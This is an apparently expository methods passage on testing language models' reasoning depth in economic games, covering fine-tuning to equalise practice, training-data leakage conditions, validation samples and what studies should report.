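Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model without giving them the weights. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) describes how this works with OpenAI. The researcher uploads a file of prompts and correct answers, and the training runs on the company's computers for up to several hours. In the paper's example, researchers fine-tuned a model to rate how familiar English words are, training it on 1,500 of 2,545 items and testing it on the other 1,045.

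The same procedure could equalise practice on games:

1. Generate several thousand games with random payoffs, each with a description of how the opponent plays, and set aside a third of them for testing. The test set should include some games with more actions than the training games have.
2. Calculate the best response to the described opponent and use it as the correct answer. Using the equilibrium instead would teach the exam habit that the researcher wants to detect.
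3. Give every model the same training file, and test it after, say, 500, 2,000 and 8,000 examples. Scores on the held-out games should level off before anyone compares the models.
4. Compare the gaps between models before and after training.

If two models score 90 and 60 per cent at first and 95 and 94 after practice, most of the original gap probably came from a difference in familiarity with the task. If they end at 95 and 75, a gap of twenty points remains unexplained. Both comparisons need a hard enough test, because two models that score near 100 per cent may still differ on harder games.

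Practice of this kind can equalise how well models read a payoff table, follow the answer format and understand that the experimenter wants the highest payoff for the player. It also weakens any preference for cooperation, because every correct answer maximises the model's own payoff. This helps researchers measure how deeply a model can reason, but it alters the behaviour they need to observe if they want to know how the commercial product will negotiate.

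Fine-tuning does not erase what a model has already learned. A model that has memorized the solution to the beauty contest will probably still reproduce it afterwards, so canonical games remain unsuitable for the comparison. The researcher also starts from the company's finished model and cannot return to the base model or undo a particular training stage. Providers may use different training methods for similar fine-tuning options, and may not offer fine-tuning for the models that matter most.

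The model may also learn the answer from the training file, as GPT-4o did when Gao and colleagues trained it on the students' choices in the 11–20 game. The main protection is to test the model on held-out games with a different structure.

### Conditions from econometrics

Economists have started to set general rules for using language models in research. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, treat a model as a black box and ask what must be true of it for a study's conclusions to hold. Their conditions depend on whether the researcher wants to predict an outcome or replace a costly measurement.

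For prediction, the condition is no training leakage. Researchers need to know whether choosing a text for the study makes it more likely that the text was in the training data. Ludwig and colleagues express this as

P(in training data | in the study) / P(in training data) − 1

The expression should equal zero, or at least be unrelated to how well the model performs. Choosing famous games badly violates this condition. If 10 per cent of all small games appear in the training text, but 95 per cent of those that researchers choose do, the expression equals 8.5. Drawing games at random from a defined family, as Manning and Horton did, brings it to zero because a game's fame does not affect its chance of being drawn.

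Ludwig and colleagues also tested whether a prompt can prevent leakage. They gave GPT-4o the first half of 10,000 descriptions of bills in the US Congress, and it completed 344 of them exactly. When they told it to ignore everything after the date of each bill, it still completed 330. With financial headlines, a similar instruction raised the number of exact completions from 60 to 73. An experimenter therefore can't prevent recall by asking a model to play as if it had never seen the game.

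Their safest recommendation is to use an open model with fixed weights and test it on material from after its release. They advise against closed models for prediction, since the training data is secret and the company may keep updating the model. They also point out that a company may train later models on what researchers send it, so a new game may not be new to those models once someone has tested it through the company's interface.

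When a model replaces a measurement, researchers need a validation sample, a random subset for which they also collect the real measurement. Suppose, for example, that a model's simulated players ask for 18.4 shekels on average across 1,000 variants of the 11–20 game. Real people play a random 200 of these variants and ask for 0.9 shekels less on average than the simulated players did in the same games. The corrected average is 17.5 shekels. In simulations by Ludwig and colleagues, which used texts instead of games, validating 125 to 250 items was enough to reduce the bias substantially. The simulated players make the human sample more informative but cannot replace it.

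Depth of reasoning fits neither case neatly, because the researcher wants to learn about the model and no human answer is the correct one. Ludwig and colleagues object to defining what is measured as whatever result a given model gives with a given prompt. They ask what anyone has learned if 60 per cent of the combinations of model and prompt point one way and 40 per cent the other. The same objection applies to defining depth as a model's score with a given prompt, since asking for step-by-step reasoning sharply changed some of the scores in Jia and colleagues' study.

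A validation sample for reasoning depth would need players whose depth is known. Researchers can write programs that reason exactly one, two or three steps, give some of them a cooperative preference, have them all play the same games, and apply the same estimator. The results for the cooperative programs would show how often a cooperative preference causes the estimator to underestimate depth. Small open models trained to a known depth would be a more realistic check.

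### What a study should report

Published guidance for economic experiments on language models deals mostly with how to run them. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 studies from leading journals and conferences and found little agreement on methods. Three studies set the temperature to 0 and five set it to 1. Four told the model about a hypothetical payment, two did so only for some tasks, and six did not. Only four reported how often the model failed to give a valid answer.

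Some of these choices affected the results when Wang and colleagues varied them. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models, with 100 simulations per condition. Asking for 25 decisions in one prompt instead of one at a time made the smaller models' choices less consistent with maximising any set of preferences. Offering a list of options instead of an open question did the same, and also changed the answers of all four models in about half of the behavioural games. Assigning a persona changed the models' preferences but not the consistency of their choices.

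Good records of such settings let another team repeat an experiment. They do not show why the model chose as it did, and none of the seven design features in the review concerns recall. A study of depth needs to report more:

| What to report | Why it matters for depth | Related guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Dated model version, dates of testing, app or programming interface | A product can change without changing its name | Wang and colleagues name dated versions; Ludwig and colleagues cite monthly changes in GPT-4o's answers |
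| Full prompts, temperature, reasoning allowance, number of runs, share of invalid answers | Each can change the score | Wang and colleagues review several of these |
| Recall tests in separate sessions | A known game may have a remembered answer | Ludwig and colleagues use text completion |
| Results on altered and randomly generated games | A method should work where a stored answer fails | Ludwig and colleagues recommend random sampling |
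| Assumed preferences, level-0 behaviour, highest level allowed and quality of fit | The same choices can give different depths | Specific to depth scores |

Researchers should report a negative result on a recall test as "we found no sign of recall" and give the number of attempts. For altered games, they should say in advance which alterations should change the right move, and report the results for each alteration separately. An average could hide that a model passes every test in which the right move stays the same and fails every test in which it changes.

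The conclusion should name the tested product and the conditions. For example, the evidence might support the claim that GPT-4o-2024-11-20, used through the API and with room to write out its reasoning, chose as a two-step player would in most of 200 new games with three actions each. "GPT-4o reasons two steps ahead" would be too broad. The same model in the app would need a separate test.
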